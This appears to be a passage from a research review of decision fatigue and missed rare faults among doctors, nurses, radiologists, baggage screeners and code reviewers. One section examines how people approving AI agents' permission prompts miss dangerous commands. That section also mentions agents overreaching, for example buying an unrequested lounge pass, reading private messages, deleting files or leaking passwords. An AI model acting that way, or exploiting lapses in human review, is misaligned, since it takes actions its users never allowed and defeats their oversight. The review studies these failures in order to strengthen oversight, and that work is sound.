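| Antibiotics are not appropriate | 50.6% | 47.6% |

We can apply signal detection theory by treating every prescription in the second row as a false approval and every prescription withheld in the first as a false rejection. Discrimination (*d*′) then stays at about 0.78, while the threshold for refusing an antibiotic (*c*) rises from 0.33 to 0.41. A drift toward the low-effort decision would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the patients who came late were sicker. The classification is also rough, because some patients in the first row will not have needed an antibiotic.

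Maier and colleagues analysed 262,456 patient visits to 2,909 Australian general practitioners to test whether prescribing changes over a doctor's working day. They expected that, as the day went on, doctors would prescribe more of the drugs that patients often ask for and fewer of the preventive drugs that doctors have to explain.

| Drug | Prediction | Change in the odds of a prescription after 15 more patients |
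|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | rise | +8.7% |
| Opioids | rise | no reliable change |
| Benzodiazepines (sedatives) | rise | −6.3% |
| Statins (for cholesterol) | fall | −21.9% |
| Osteoporosis drugs | fall | −25.0% |

Three of the five results fit the prediction. At the average prescribing rates, the odds for antibiotics imply a rise from 12.1% to about 13.1% of visits, and the odds for statins imply a fall from 3.6% to 2.8%. Every result except the one for benzodiazepines also appeared in data from 2000 to 2003.

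The same results could appear if patients' reasons for visiting changed over the day. People who fall ill during the day may take the late appointments, while those who need a routine review of long-term drugs may book early ones. Antibiotic prescriptions would then rise and statin prescriptions would fall even if every doctor decided the same way all day. The adjustments covered the patient's age and sex, among other things, but not the reason for the visit.

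*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* reports no consistent trend over the day in antibiotic prescriptions for upper respiratory infections, unlike studies that found an increase.

Doctors also seem to order fewer tests late in the day. Hsiang and colleagues (2019), cited by Daljord and colleagues, found that patients with later appointments were less likely to get screening for breast and colorectal cancer. The 20 doctors in *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* tended as a group to order more tests per patient in the first hour of the day than in the last, but the difference was clear for only a minority of them. Screening is easy to put off until the next visit, so doctors who are running late may skip it even if they aren't tired.

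In a study by Baer and Schnall (2021), which Maier and colleagues cite, credit officers at a bank approved fewer loans around midday than early in the day. Refusing a loan may take less effort than approving it, as was the case for parole. But if officers handled the simplest applications first, more of those left by midday would have been doubtful. The lower approval rate therefore doesn't show that they wrongly refused more customers.

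### Swedish nurses on the telephone

The strongest test found no decision fatigue. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied records of 231,076 calls to 174 nurses at a Swedish medical helpline. The nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care on a five-point scale. The researchers fixed their predictions and methods before they had the data, so they couldn't choose whichever analysis showed an effect. They predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, the safer choice when in doubt, and would more often give their usual rating for that type of call.

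The main comparison covered 9,648 afternoon calls that came in while two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been working for about half an hour and had taken four. The system assigned calls to nurses more or less at random, so both groups had similar callers at the same time of day.

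The nurses near the end of their shift rated calls 0.07 points higher on average, and the odds that they chose their usual rating were 7% higher. Both differences could easily be due to chance or too small to matter. In a second comparison, between calls just before and just after breaks, both differences were slight and in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

Andersson and colleagues report that the data favoured no effect over the predicted effect by more than 22 to 1 in all four tests. These ratios, called Bayes factors, overstate the evidence for no effect. They depend on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible in advance, and the calculation allowed for effects of 10 points or more on a scale from 0 to 4. With a prediction that broad, almost any small difference counts as evidence for no effect. If the calculation had assumed a typical effect of a fifth of a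 standard deviation, the size the researchers designed the study to detect, the urgency ratings from the overlapping shifts would have favoured fatigue by about 1.4 to 1, which is hardly evidence either way.

The range of plausible effects suggests that six extra hours of work raised urgency ratings by at most about 0.15 points. That rules out a change comparable to the one some of the same researchers had reported at an orthopaedic clinic, where surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and 20% of the last.

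The study also shows how easily a change over the day can be mistaken for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m., but those who had just started in the afternoon gave nearly the same ratings as those about to finish. Andersson and colleagues think the rise probably reflects different callers, partly because other clinics close.

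Fatigue may still have made the nurses less accurate. If tired nurses overrated some calls and underrated others, the average rating would not change. The nurses also averaged almost five minutes between calls, including time to write notes, so the results may not apply to people who decide without a pause.

### Separating fatigue from its imitators

A changing mix of patients can produce effects as large as those in the studies of doctors. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics to half of patients with respiratory infections and to nobody else. If patients with these infections make up 20% of early visits and 26% of late ones, the antibiotic rate rises from 10% to 13%. Schedulers can cause the same problem by giving complicated patients the first or last appointment of the day.

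Delays add up during a session, so the last patients may get less time, but this probably explains little of the rise in needless antibiotics. Neprash and colleagues found that the rate of needless prescribing was 0.11 percentage points higher for each minute less that a visit lasted. To explain Linder's 3-point rise, late visits would have to be 27 minutes shorter, which is more than the length of a typical visit.

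Randomizing the order of items would remove all but chance differences between early and late items. Researchers would also have to fix the number of items before each break, or reviewers could still postpone long cases to the next session, as in Glöckner's simulation. If late items still received different verdicts, the cause would have to lie in the reviewer or the session.

Putting cases in random order would not show whether fatigue, hunger or a shortage of time caused a change in decisions. Researchers could separate these causes by, for example, randomly assigning some reviewers a rest without food and others more time for the same number of items. Reviewers may also come to expect fewer faults as they work, as Fysh and Bindemann's students may have done.

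Testing whether reviewers make more mistakes, and not just different decisions, would also require a blind audit and a much larger sample. A study would need about 1,600 early and 1,600 late items to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the approval rate from 50% to 45%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in missed faults from 20% to 30%, it would need about 290 faulty items in each group, or about 5,800 items in each group if 5% are faulty.

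## Rare faults, repetition and the approval of AI agents' actions

Reviewers can also miss faults because they rarely see one, or because they have approved the same kind of request many times. Both can happen without a quota or a short time limit. People who supervise AI agents face both risks, since most of an agent's requests are harmless and look alike.

### Rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Even with no time limit, they missed far more tools when tools were rare.

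Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' normal work, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

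| Task | Share of cases with a target | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images like baggage scans | 50% or 1% | 7% | 30% |
| Tools among other objects | 50% or 2% | 10% | 31% |
| The same, with a key to reverse the last answer | 50% or 2% | 4% | 10% |
| Mammograms | 50% or about 1% | 12% | 30% |

The 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were visible. All six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists caught more cancers in the laboratory even though they knew no patient depended on that session, which should have made them less careful. Interruptions or a heavier workload in the clinic could still explain part of the difference.

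Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that newly trained airport screeners also detected more banned objects when these were common. They kept the improvement when the objects became rare again, so practice may have helped.

A reviewer who reliably catches common faults may still miss a rare kind. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a phone game about baggage screening in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the difference.

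### Why people miss rare targets

The usual explanation is that people raise their decision threshold, meaning they need stronger evidence to reject an item. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, concludes that when targets are rare, people detect a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. This is partly sensible because, under the earlier formula for the best threshold, the evidence needed to reject an item is 99 times as strong when 1% of items are faulty as when 50% are, if the consequences of mistakes stay the same.

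The mammogram results suggest that the radiologists' discrimination differed between the clinic and the laboratory, as well as their threshold. They flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates imply a higher threshold (*c*) in the clinic, at 0.2 compared with −0.3, but also weaker discrimination (*d*′), at 1.4 compared with 1.8. If only the threshold had differed, the radiologists would have flagged about 10% of healthy cases in the clinic. They may have searched less thoroughly there, though 100 cases are too few to be sure.

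Fleck and Mitroff proposed that people often see a rare target but press the usual key out of habit. They let half their participants reverse the previous answer, which cut misses of rare tools from 27% to 10%. They concluded that rarity no longer mattered once people could correct themselves. But these participants still missed 10% of rare tools and 4% of common ones, and a group of ten people is too small to rule out a remaining effect. Such slips are unlikely to explain missed cancers, because these searches took three seconds or less and radiologists spend much longer on an image. They are more plausible when someone is approving an agent's commands, and that person may notice the mistake after the command has run.

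In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the researchers' models, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of the target's rarity.

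However, people reported mind wandering after they had searched. Those who rarely had a target to find reported more of it than the other group only in searches that contained a target, although nobody could know in advance which searches did. Finding the target may have convinced people that they had been concentrating. If so, mind wandering and missed targets are linked partly because missing a target made people more likely to report that their minds had wandered.

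### Warnings that people have dismissed before

People who see the same security warning repeatedly pay it less attention and comply with it less often, according to research cited in *Safety Nudges* (2026). Psychologists call this habituation. It may also affect doctors, who override most of the alerts about possible drug interactions that their prescribing software shows them.

A high override rate, like a high approval rate, does not prove carelessness, because most alerts may be irrelevant. To demonstrate habituation, researchers would have to find that doctors become less likely to act on an alert that matters after dismissing many irrelevant ones. Even a weaker response to repeats of the same alert can be reasonable, because the doctor may have dealt with the problem the first time.

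### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. The reported rejection rate therefore fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, Claude Code may have made fewer bad requests, or the two figures may cover different users.

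Users reject the remaining 3% of commands, which suggests that they read at least some prompts. Few commands are dangerous, so users probably reject most of these for other reasons.

The approval rate also leaves out commands that run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If these users had exempted only safe commands, the remaining prompts would be riskier than average, and a careful user would approve a smaller share of them.

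Some users may read a prompt and still be unable to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the program run any code in the script. The paper found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 problem reports it examined. A clearer prompt could help these users, but more time to study the same command might not.

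*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes checking whether review is weakening by looking at whether people still ask for more information when the stakes rise. This would reveal more than the approval rate, though someone who asks nothing may have understood the request.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so there was usually enough information to recognise the danger.

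Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, tiredness or a growing expectation that every command would be safe could explain this decline.

The decline could also appear if no tester's behaviour changed. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it placed the commands at random. Suppose half the testers are careful and stop 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and stop 5%. Early in the session, the testers stop 17% on average. If only the hasty testers get through 50 prompts before the planted command appears, the rate late in the session is 5%.

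Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so it's unclear whether the testers who saw the dangerous command late were worse at recognising danger or just less willing to reject anything.

The testers had less to lose than developers do, because they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the result in an article arguing for its automated replacement for human approval, so an independent replication would be valuable. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it arrives in a familiar prompt, but weak evidence of how often developers do so in their own work.

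### What developers say they approve

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked about seven kinds of action, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

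Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful with its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A developer may reasonably think that a later check can catch bad code, but checking the finished code would not reveal that the agent had deleted files or leaked a password while it worked.

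Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't mean that learning about risks makes people careless, because developers who are more aware of the problem may also be more aware of their own habits, or more willing to admit them.

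Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have moved their attention from individual requests to the work as a whole. An approval rate would reflect their greater use of automatic approval but not their more frequent interruptions.

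### Reviews of agent-written code

Developers also review the code that agents write, usually as a pull request (a proposed change to a project). In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests from early 2025, by 400 reviewers who had each done at least ten. They put each person's reviews in order and compared them by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

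| | First tenth of experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Approved, as a share of reviews with a verdict | 71% | 88% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. When each person's reviews are split into an earlier and a later period, approvals rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, partly because this comparison averages over more reviews. The smaller rise is the safer estimate of how much people changed, because the last tenth of reviews may include a larger share by the busiest reviewers. Of all reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

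The typical delay between a pull request's arrival and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The delay includes the time a request spent waiting, so the increase doesn't mean people read more slowly. Yu and colleagues think reviewers may have had longer queues. Other developers describe similar pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which links the volume of AI-written code to fatigue and shallower review.

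### Habituation or justified trust

If the agents' code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality.

Some researchers argue that the fall in comments points to habituation, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the code would have kept inspecting it as thoroughly. But comments mostly record problems, so a reviewer who finds fewer will write less and approve more, however closely they read. This could also explain why the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most.

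In the same projects, approvals of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' requests rose, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Better agent code would have produced the same contrast. Agents' pull requests hardly changed in size, which makes it less likely that the work got easier, but teams may have learned which tasks agents do well.

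The best evidence for habituation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. If better code had caused the whole rise in approval, the date should have been the better predictor. However, experience grows as time passes, and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. The rise was clear only among reviewers of GitHub's agent, Copilot, but the other agents had fewer reviewers, so the study could have missed a change among them.

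Reading less can also be justified. Suppose a careful check takes two minutes and always finds a fault that would otherwise take ten hours to repair. If one change in 100 is faulty, the check saves an average of six minutes of repair and is worth doing. If agents improve until one in 1,000 is faulty, it saves only 36 seconds, so it is better to skip it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) similarly points out that people may learn with exposure to follow a tool when it is likely to be right and resist it when it is likely to be wrong.

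But reviewers can learn this only if they find out about their mistakes. Someone who approves a change without reading it and hears of no problem may conclude that the code was good, even if it contains a fault that takes months to appear. Their trust would then grow whether or not the code was sound. An audit of changes approved early and late in each reviewer's record could show whether more faults got through over time.

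### Do fewer requests make people more careful?

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, offers a partial test. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on all 18 actions. In another, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions, and people decided on the other ten.

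| | 18 requests | 10 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that went beyond the task | 39% | 70% |
| Approval rate for those requests | 40.3% | 46.1% |
| Average time per request | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |

The people who had fewer requests to review spent longer on each but were no better at stopping the unnecessary ones. Going by research on rare targets, they should have been better, because unnecessary requests made up a larger share of what they saw. The difference in approval rates is small enough to be due to chance.

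The experiment is weak evidence about real queues. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause habituation, and developers can face hundreds in a day. The second group may also have trusted the model's screening. Not every approval was a mistake, because some people may have been glad to get the lounge pass. In the group with 18 requests, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, while only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling.

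Yan did not vary the time allowed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly people found errors in an agent's work, but it varied the display and set no time limit. People who saw a detailed record of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

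A more direct experiment would randomly assign developers to receive 10, 50 or 200 requests in a session, with a short or long time limit for each request. The researchers would plant dangerous commands at random points and also count how many harmless ones people rejected. If people caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as the number of requests rose, even when they had plenty of time, haste could not be the only cause.

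## What protects decision quality when volume exceeds capacity

The remedies for an overloaded queue all have side effects, and several take time from a reviewer who already has too little.

### Spending time where the risk is

Suppose one reviewer has 480 minutes for 500 items and finds a given fault within *t* minutes with probability

1 − *e*⁻⁰·³ᵗ.

If the reviewer divides the time equally, each item gets 58 seconds and the reviewer catches 25% of faults. Now suppose software ranks the items by risk, and the riskiest 50 hold 80% of the faults. The reviewer spends 6 minutes on each of those 50 and 4 minutes on each of 45 items picked at random from the other 450. The share of faults caught is then

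0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.68,

or 68%. The 0.83 and 0.70 are the chances of finding a fault in 6 and 4 minutes, and the 0.1 is there because the random 45 are a tenth of the low-risk items.

The result depends on how well the ranking predicts faults. If it does no better than chance, the 50 items ranked riskiest will contain, on average, only 10% of the faults, the same as any other 50 items.

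| Use of the 480 minutes | Riskiest 50 hold 80% of faults | They hold 45% | They hold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time for all 500 | 25% caught | 25% | 25% |
| 6 minutes for each of the riskiest 50, 4 for each of a random 45 | 68% | 41% | 15% |
| 9.6 minutes for each of the riskiest 50, none for the rest | 76% | 42% | 9% |

The plan in the middle row catches more faults than equal time as long as the riskiest tenth of items holds more than about 24% of the faults. The model leaves out the time it takes to open and understand each item, and including it weakens the case for giving every item a brief look. If this takes half a minute per item, equal time catches only 13% of faults, while the middle plan catches 14% even if the ranking is no better than chance.

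The 405 items that nobody examines still need a decision. If the reviewer approves them all, 18% of the faults get through even when the ranking is good. Holding them avoids those false approvals but lengthens the queue and delays items that are mostly sound.

### Why the low-risk items need a random audit

With a good ranking, the reviewer would catch more faults by skipping the 45 random items. But the reviewer cannot tell whether the ranking is good by checking only the items ranked highest. Suppose 25 of the day's 500 items are faulty. Among the 50 items ranked riskiest, the reviewer would find about 17 faults if the ranking is good and about two if it is worthless. A reviewer who finds two cannot tell whether the ranking has failed or few faults arrived that day.

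The reviewer can use the random sample to tell these explanations apart. The reviewer samples a tenth of the 450 low-risk items and finds 70% of the faults in the sample, so each fault found represents about 14 among the 450. Over five days, the reviewer would find about two faults in the sample if the ranking is good and eight if it is worthless. A smaller decline in the ranking's quality would take longer to detect, since audits need large samples when faults are rare.

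The sample must be random to show how many faults remain. It also matters for retraining the software. If developers use only faults from the items the software ranked as risky, it may never learn to recognise the kinds of fault it misses.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest test of risk ranking comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more,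 but radiologists were supposed to read each scan themselves before turning on the marks.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

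| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings on difficult scans | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is less clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the result shows AI-supported reading was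 not much worse on this measure and may have been better.

The sensitivity figures probably exaggerate the gain. They are based on 420 cancers in the AI group (338 + 82) and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Without AI, some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been diagnosed after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. If we assume that 355 cancers would have been diagnosed in each group within two years, 82 interval cancers imply a sensitivity of 77% with AI, compared with 74% without.

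Finding a cancer early can still be valuable. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind least likely to become dangerous. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. If the extra cancers would have grown, women in the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers at the next round of screening.

The trial tested the ranking, marks and risk scores together, so it cannot separate their effects. The researchers showed radiologists the risk scores to make them quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk scans and slower to suspect it in low-risk ones, which is how the best decision threshold should move when faults become more or less common. The radiologists had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them, so they did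 not simply obey the software.

Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' screening experience, and less experienced readers may defer to the software more. The trial also counted readings rather than minutes, so the time saved may differ from 44%.

### Letting software clear items alone

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan. A Spanish trial tested a method in which software cleared low-risk scans without a radiologist. The trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), applied this method and standard double reading in parallel to the scans of 31,301 women. The AI method cut radiologists' workload by 64% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it recalled 15% more women, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase.

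Standard reading covered the same scans, so the trial could detect cancers that the software wrongly cleared and radiologists found, but not immediately those that both methods missed. An organisation that adopted the AI method alone would lose the check that standard reading provided and would need a random audit to replace it.

### Work and errors that move elsewhere

Automated screening changes which faults people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the software version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found. A developer who tested the software only on faults that people already catch would therefore overestimate how much the upgrade helped.

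Many interval cancers do not result from anyone's error. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied 119 of them in Switzerland. Radiologists who re-examined the original scans saw no sign of cancer in 82 (69%) and judged the other 37 potentially missed. Giving the top score to 45% of interval cancers is therefore useful, since only about a tenth of all scans should get that score. In the worked example, a ranking this good would let the reviewer catch 41% of faults, compared with 25% if every item got equal time.

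The items left for people are also harder on average. Take the earlier queue of 500 requests a day, which need three minutes each on average, and suppose a filter settles 340 simple ones that would have taken a minute and a half each. The other 160 need more than six minutes each on average, so the filter removes 68% of the requests but only 34% of the work, and the load falls from 3.1 to about 2.1. A manager who kept the three-minute budget would count the 160 as a full day's work for one person, and would be asking for hasty decisions on the most difficult items.

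Some work moves to another stage. The Spanish method saved reading time but sent more women for further tests, and AI support in MASAI did not reduce the number of consensus meetings. Software can also fail. It gave no score to 0.7% of scans in MASAI's AI group, and radiologists could read those in the usual way. But a department that had cut its staff to match the smaller workload would struggle if the software stopped working for a week.

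### More hours and more breaks

Extra reviewers help no matter how poor the ranking is. Two people who split the 500 items equally catch 44% of the faults, and four people catch 68%, the same share as one person with the good ranking. Ranking is therefore much cheaper than extra staff when it works, but extra staff are safer when nobody knows whether it does.

The best evidence that time matters comes from the patent office, where examiners granted weaker patents when promotions cut the time they were allotted for each application. Incentives to finish work steadily, such as the office's 2011 score, can prevent a rush at the deadline, but they don't give examiners more time for each application.

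Breaks could help if attention fades within a session. According to a 2018 newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, airport data showed that baggage screeners under a high workload began to detect fewer banned items after ten minutes. Detection first dropped by 2%, then fell faster as they continued. The newsletter also says that breaks generally improve performance in attention tasks. However, the Swedish helpline nurses, who had several minutes between calls, made similar decisions before and after breaks.

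A break uses time that a reviewer could spend on items. If breaks take up a tenth of the day, the reviewer has to find faults 11% faster in the remaining time to catch as many as before. Rotation loses less working time where there is other work to do. At one European airport, screeners change position about every 20 minutes, so they get a break from X-ray images while they keep working. Caps on volume also reduce how much gets reviewed, leaving items unread unless there are extra staff.

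### Second readers

A second reader may catch what the first one misses. If each catches 80% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. But Germany's breast screening programme detected only about 70 to 72% of cancers from 2011 to 2016 despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If every cancer were equally visible and the readers' mistakes were independent, each reader would have caught fewer than half. More likely, both readers miss the same cancers, including those that do not show on the scan.

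Two readers can also increase false rejections. If each wrongly rejects 2% of sound items and either can reject an item alone, together they reject almost 4%. Screening programmes limit this with a consensus meeting or a third person who settles disagreements, which takes even more time.

A second reader may add nothing when time is short. In the search model, two people who each spend three minutes on an item find the same number of faults as one person who spends six. Two readers do better only if they know or look for different things, and they do worse if both need time to understand the item first. The extra checks by supervisors that the patent office introduced in fiscal 2026 have the same limit, because they take up supervisors' time.

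MASAI shows that one radiologist with software can replace two on most scans. The trial had no group in which one radiologist read the scans alone without software, so it did not measure how much the second radiologist contributed.

### Peer review among food inspectors

Colleagues can occasionally review items together and discuss where they differ, instead of rechecking each decision. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, tested this with restaurant inspectors in King County, Washington. He randomly assigned half the staff to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and each scored health code violations separately. The department used their disagreements to choose topics for weekly training sessions.

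The paired inspectors disagreed on 60% of visits, even though they saw the same kitchen at the same time. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups had done alone. Peer review led inspectors to cite 17 to 19% more violations and made them more consistent with each other. According to Ho, the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations.

Because assignment was random, peer review very probably caused the increase. But the trial had no independent record of which violations were real. Inspectors may have become better at spotting problems, or they may have lowered their threshold for citing them, which would also produce some false rejections. The task also differs from desk review, because an inspector works alone on site and may have to argue with the owner.

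Peer review among food inspectors may have worked better than the attorneys' checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals because the inspectors used their disagreements to clarify the rules for everyone, while the Board's attorneys wrote to one judge at a time.

The county later made peer review routine. Elias (2017), in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*, puts each inspector's total training and development time at 189 hours a year with peer review, up from 145. The extra 44 hours are about 2% of working time.

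### Test images in baggage screening

Airports project fake threats onto X-ray images of bags to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and measure how many threats they catch. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, given to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. When a screener reported a threat, the system immediately showed whether the image contained a fake one. If it did, the screener had to check the bag again without it.

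The scores are related to real performance. The airport also sent people through security with banned items, and screeners caught 79% of the 1,184 items hidden in bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% better odds of catching a hidden item, which would raise an average screener's rate from 79% to about 85%. But screeners caught a larger share of projected items than of hidden ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener catches 90% of real threats.

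Comparing individuals also takes many test images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison when scores were below 90%, but they recommend more if a low score leads to compulsory retraining. The airport added a test item to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, someone who reviews 160 items a day would need about a month of working days to see 100 test items.

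Some projected items look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers found that screeners more easily spotted items that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag. Without this flaw, the miss rate at the airport would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The flaw inflates scores only slightly, but screeners who learn to look for it could miss real threats.

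None of these studies tests whether projected images make screeners better at catching real threats. Scores at the European airport rose over the four years, but the screeners may have had more training or come to recognise the images, and there was no comparison group that worked without the images. Targets may also still be too rare. Even with test images in 2.9% of bags, they are almost as rare as the tools that people often missed in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. The feedback screeners get from the images may matter more than how often the images appear, because screeners otherwise seldom learn that they have missed something.

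The feedback can also mislead screeners. Those who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test item. Buser and colleagues therefore also recommend frequent tests with real objects.

### Making a justified rejection easier

In the earlier example, a busy reviewer needed stronger evidence to reject an item because a rejection took half an hour longer to write. A form with standard reasons, a draft written by software, or help from a colleague could save most of that half hour and lower the evidence threshold again.

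*Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) describes a similar experiment at the US patent office, in which examiners received comments from scientific experts on the applications they were reviewing. Examiners then searched the scientific literature more and granted fewer patents at the first decision. This fits the idea that help with finding evidence makes rejection easier, but the experts may also have told examiners things they would not have found even with more time. The effect was weaker and the cost higher than earlier writers had expected.

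Making rejection easy without requiring a real reason leads to careless rejections, as Cigna's batches of denials show. Reviewers should still have to identify the fault, and audits should cover rejections as well as approvals.

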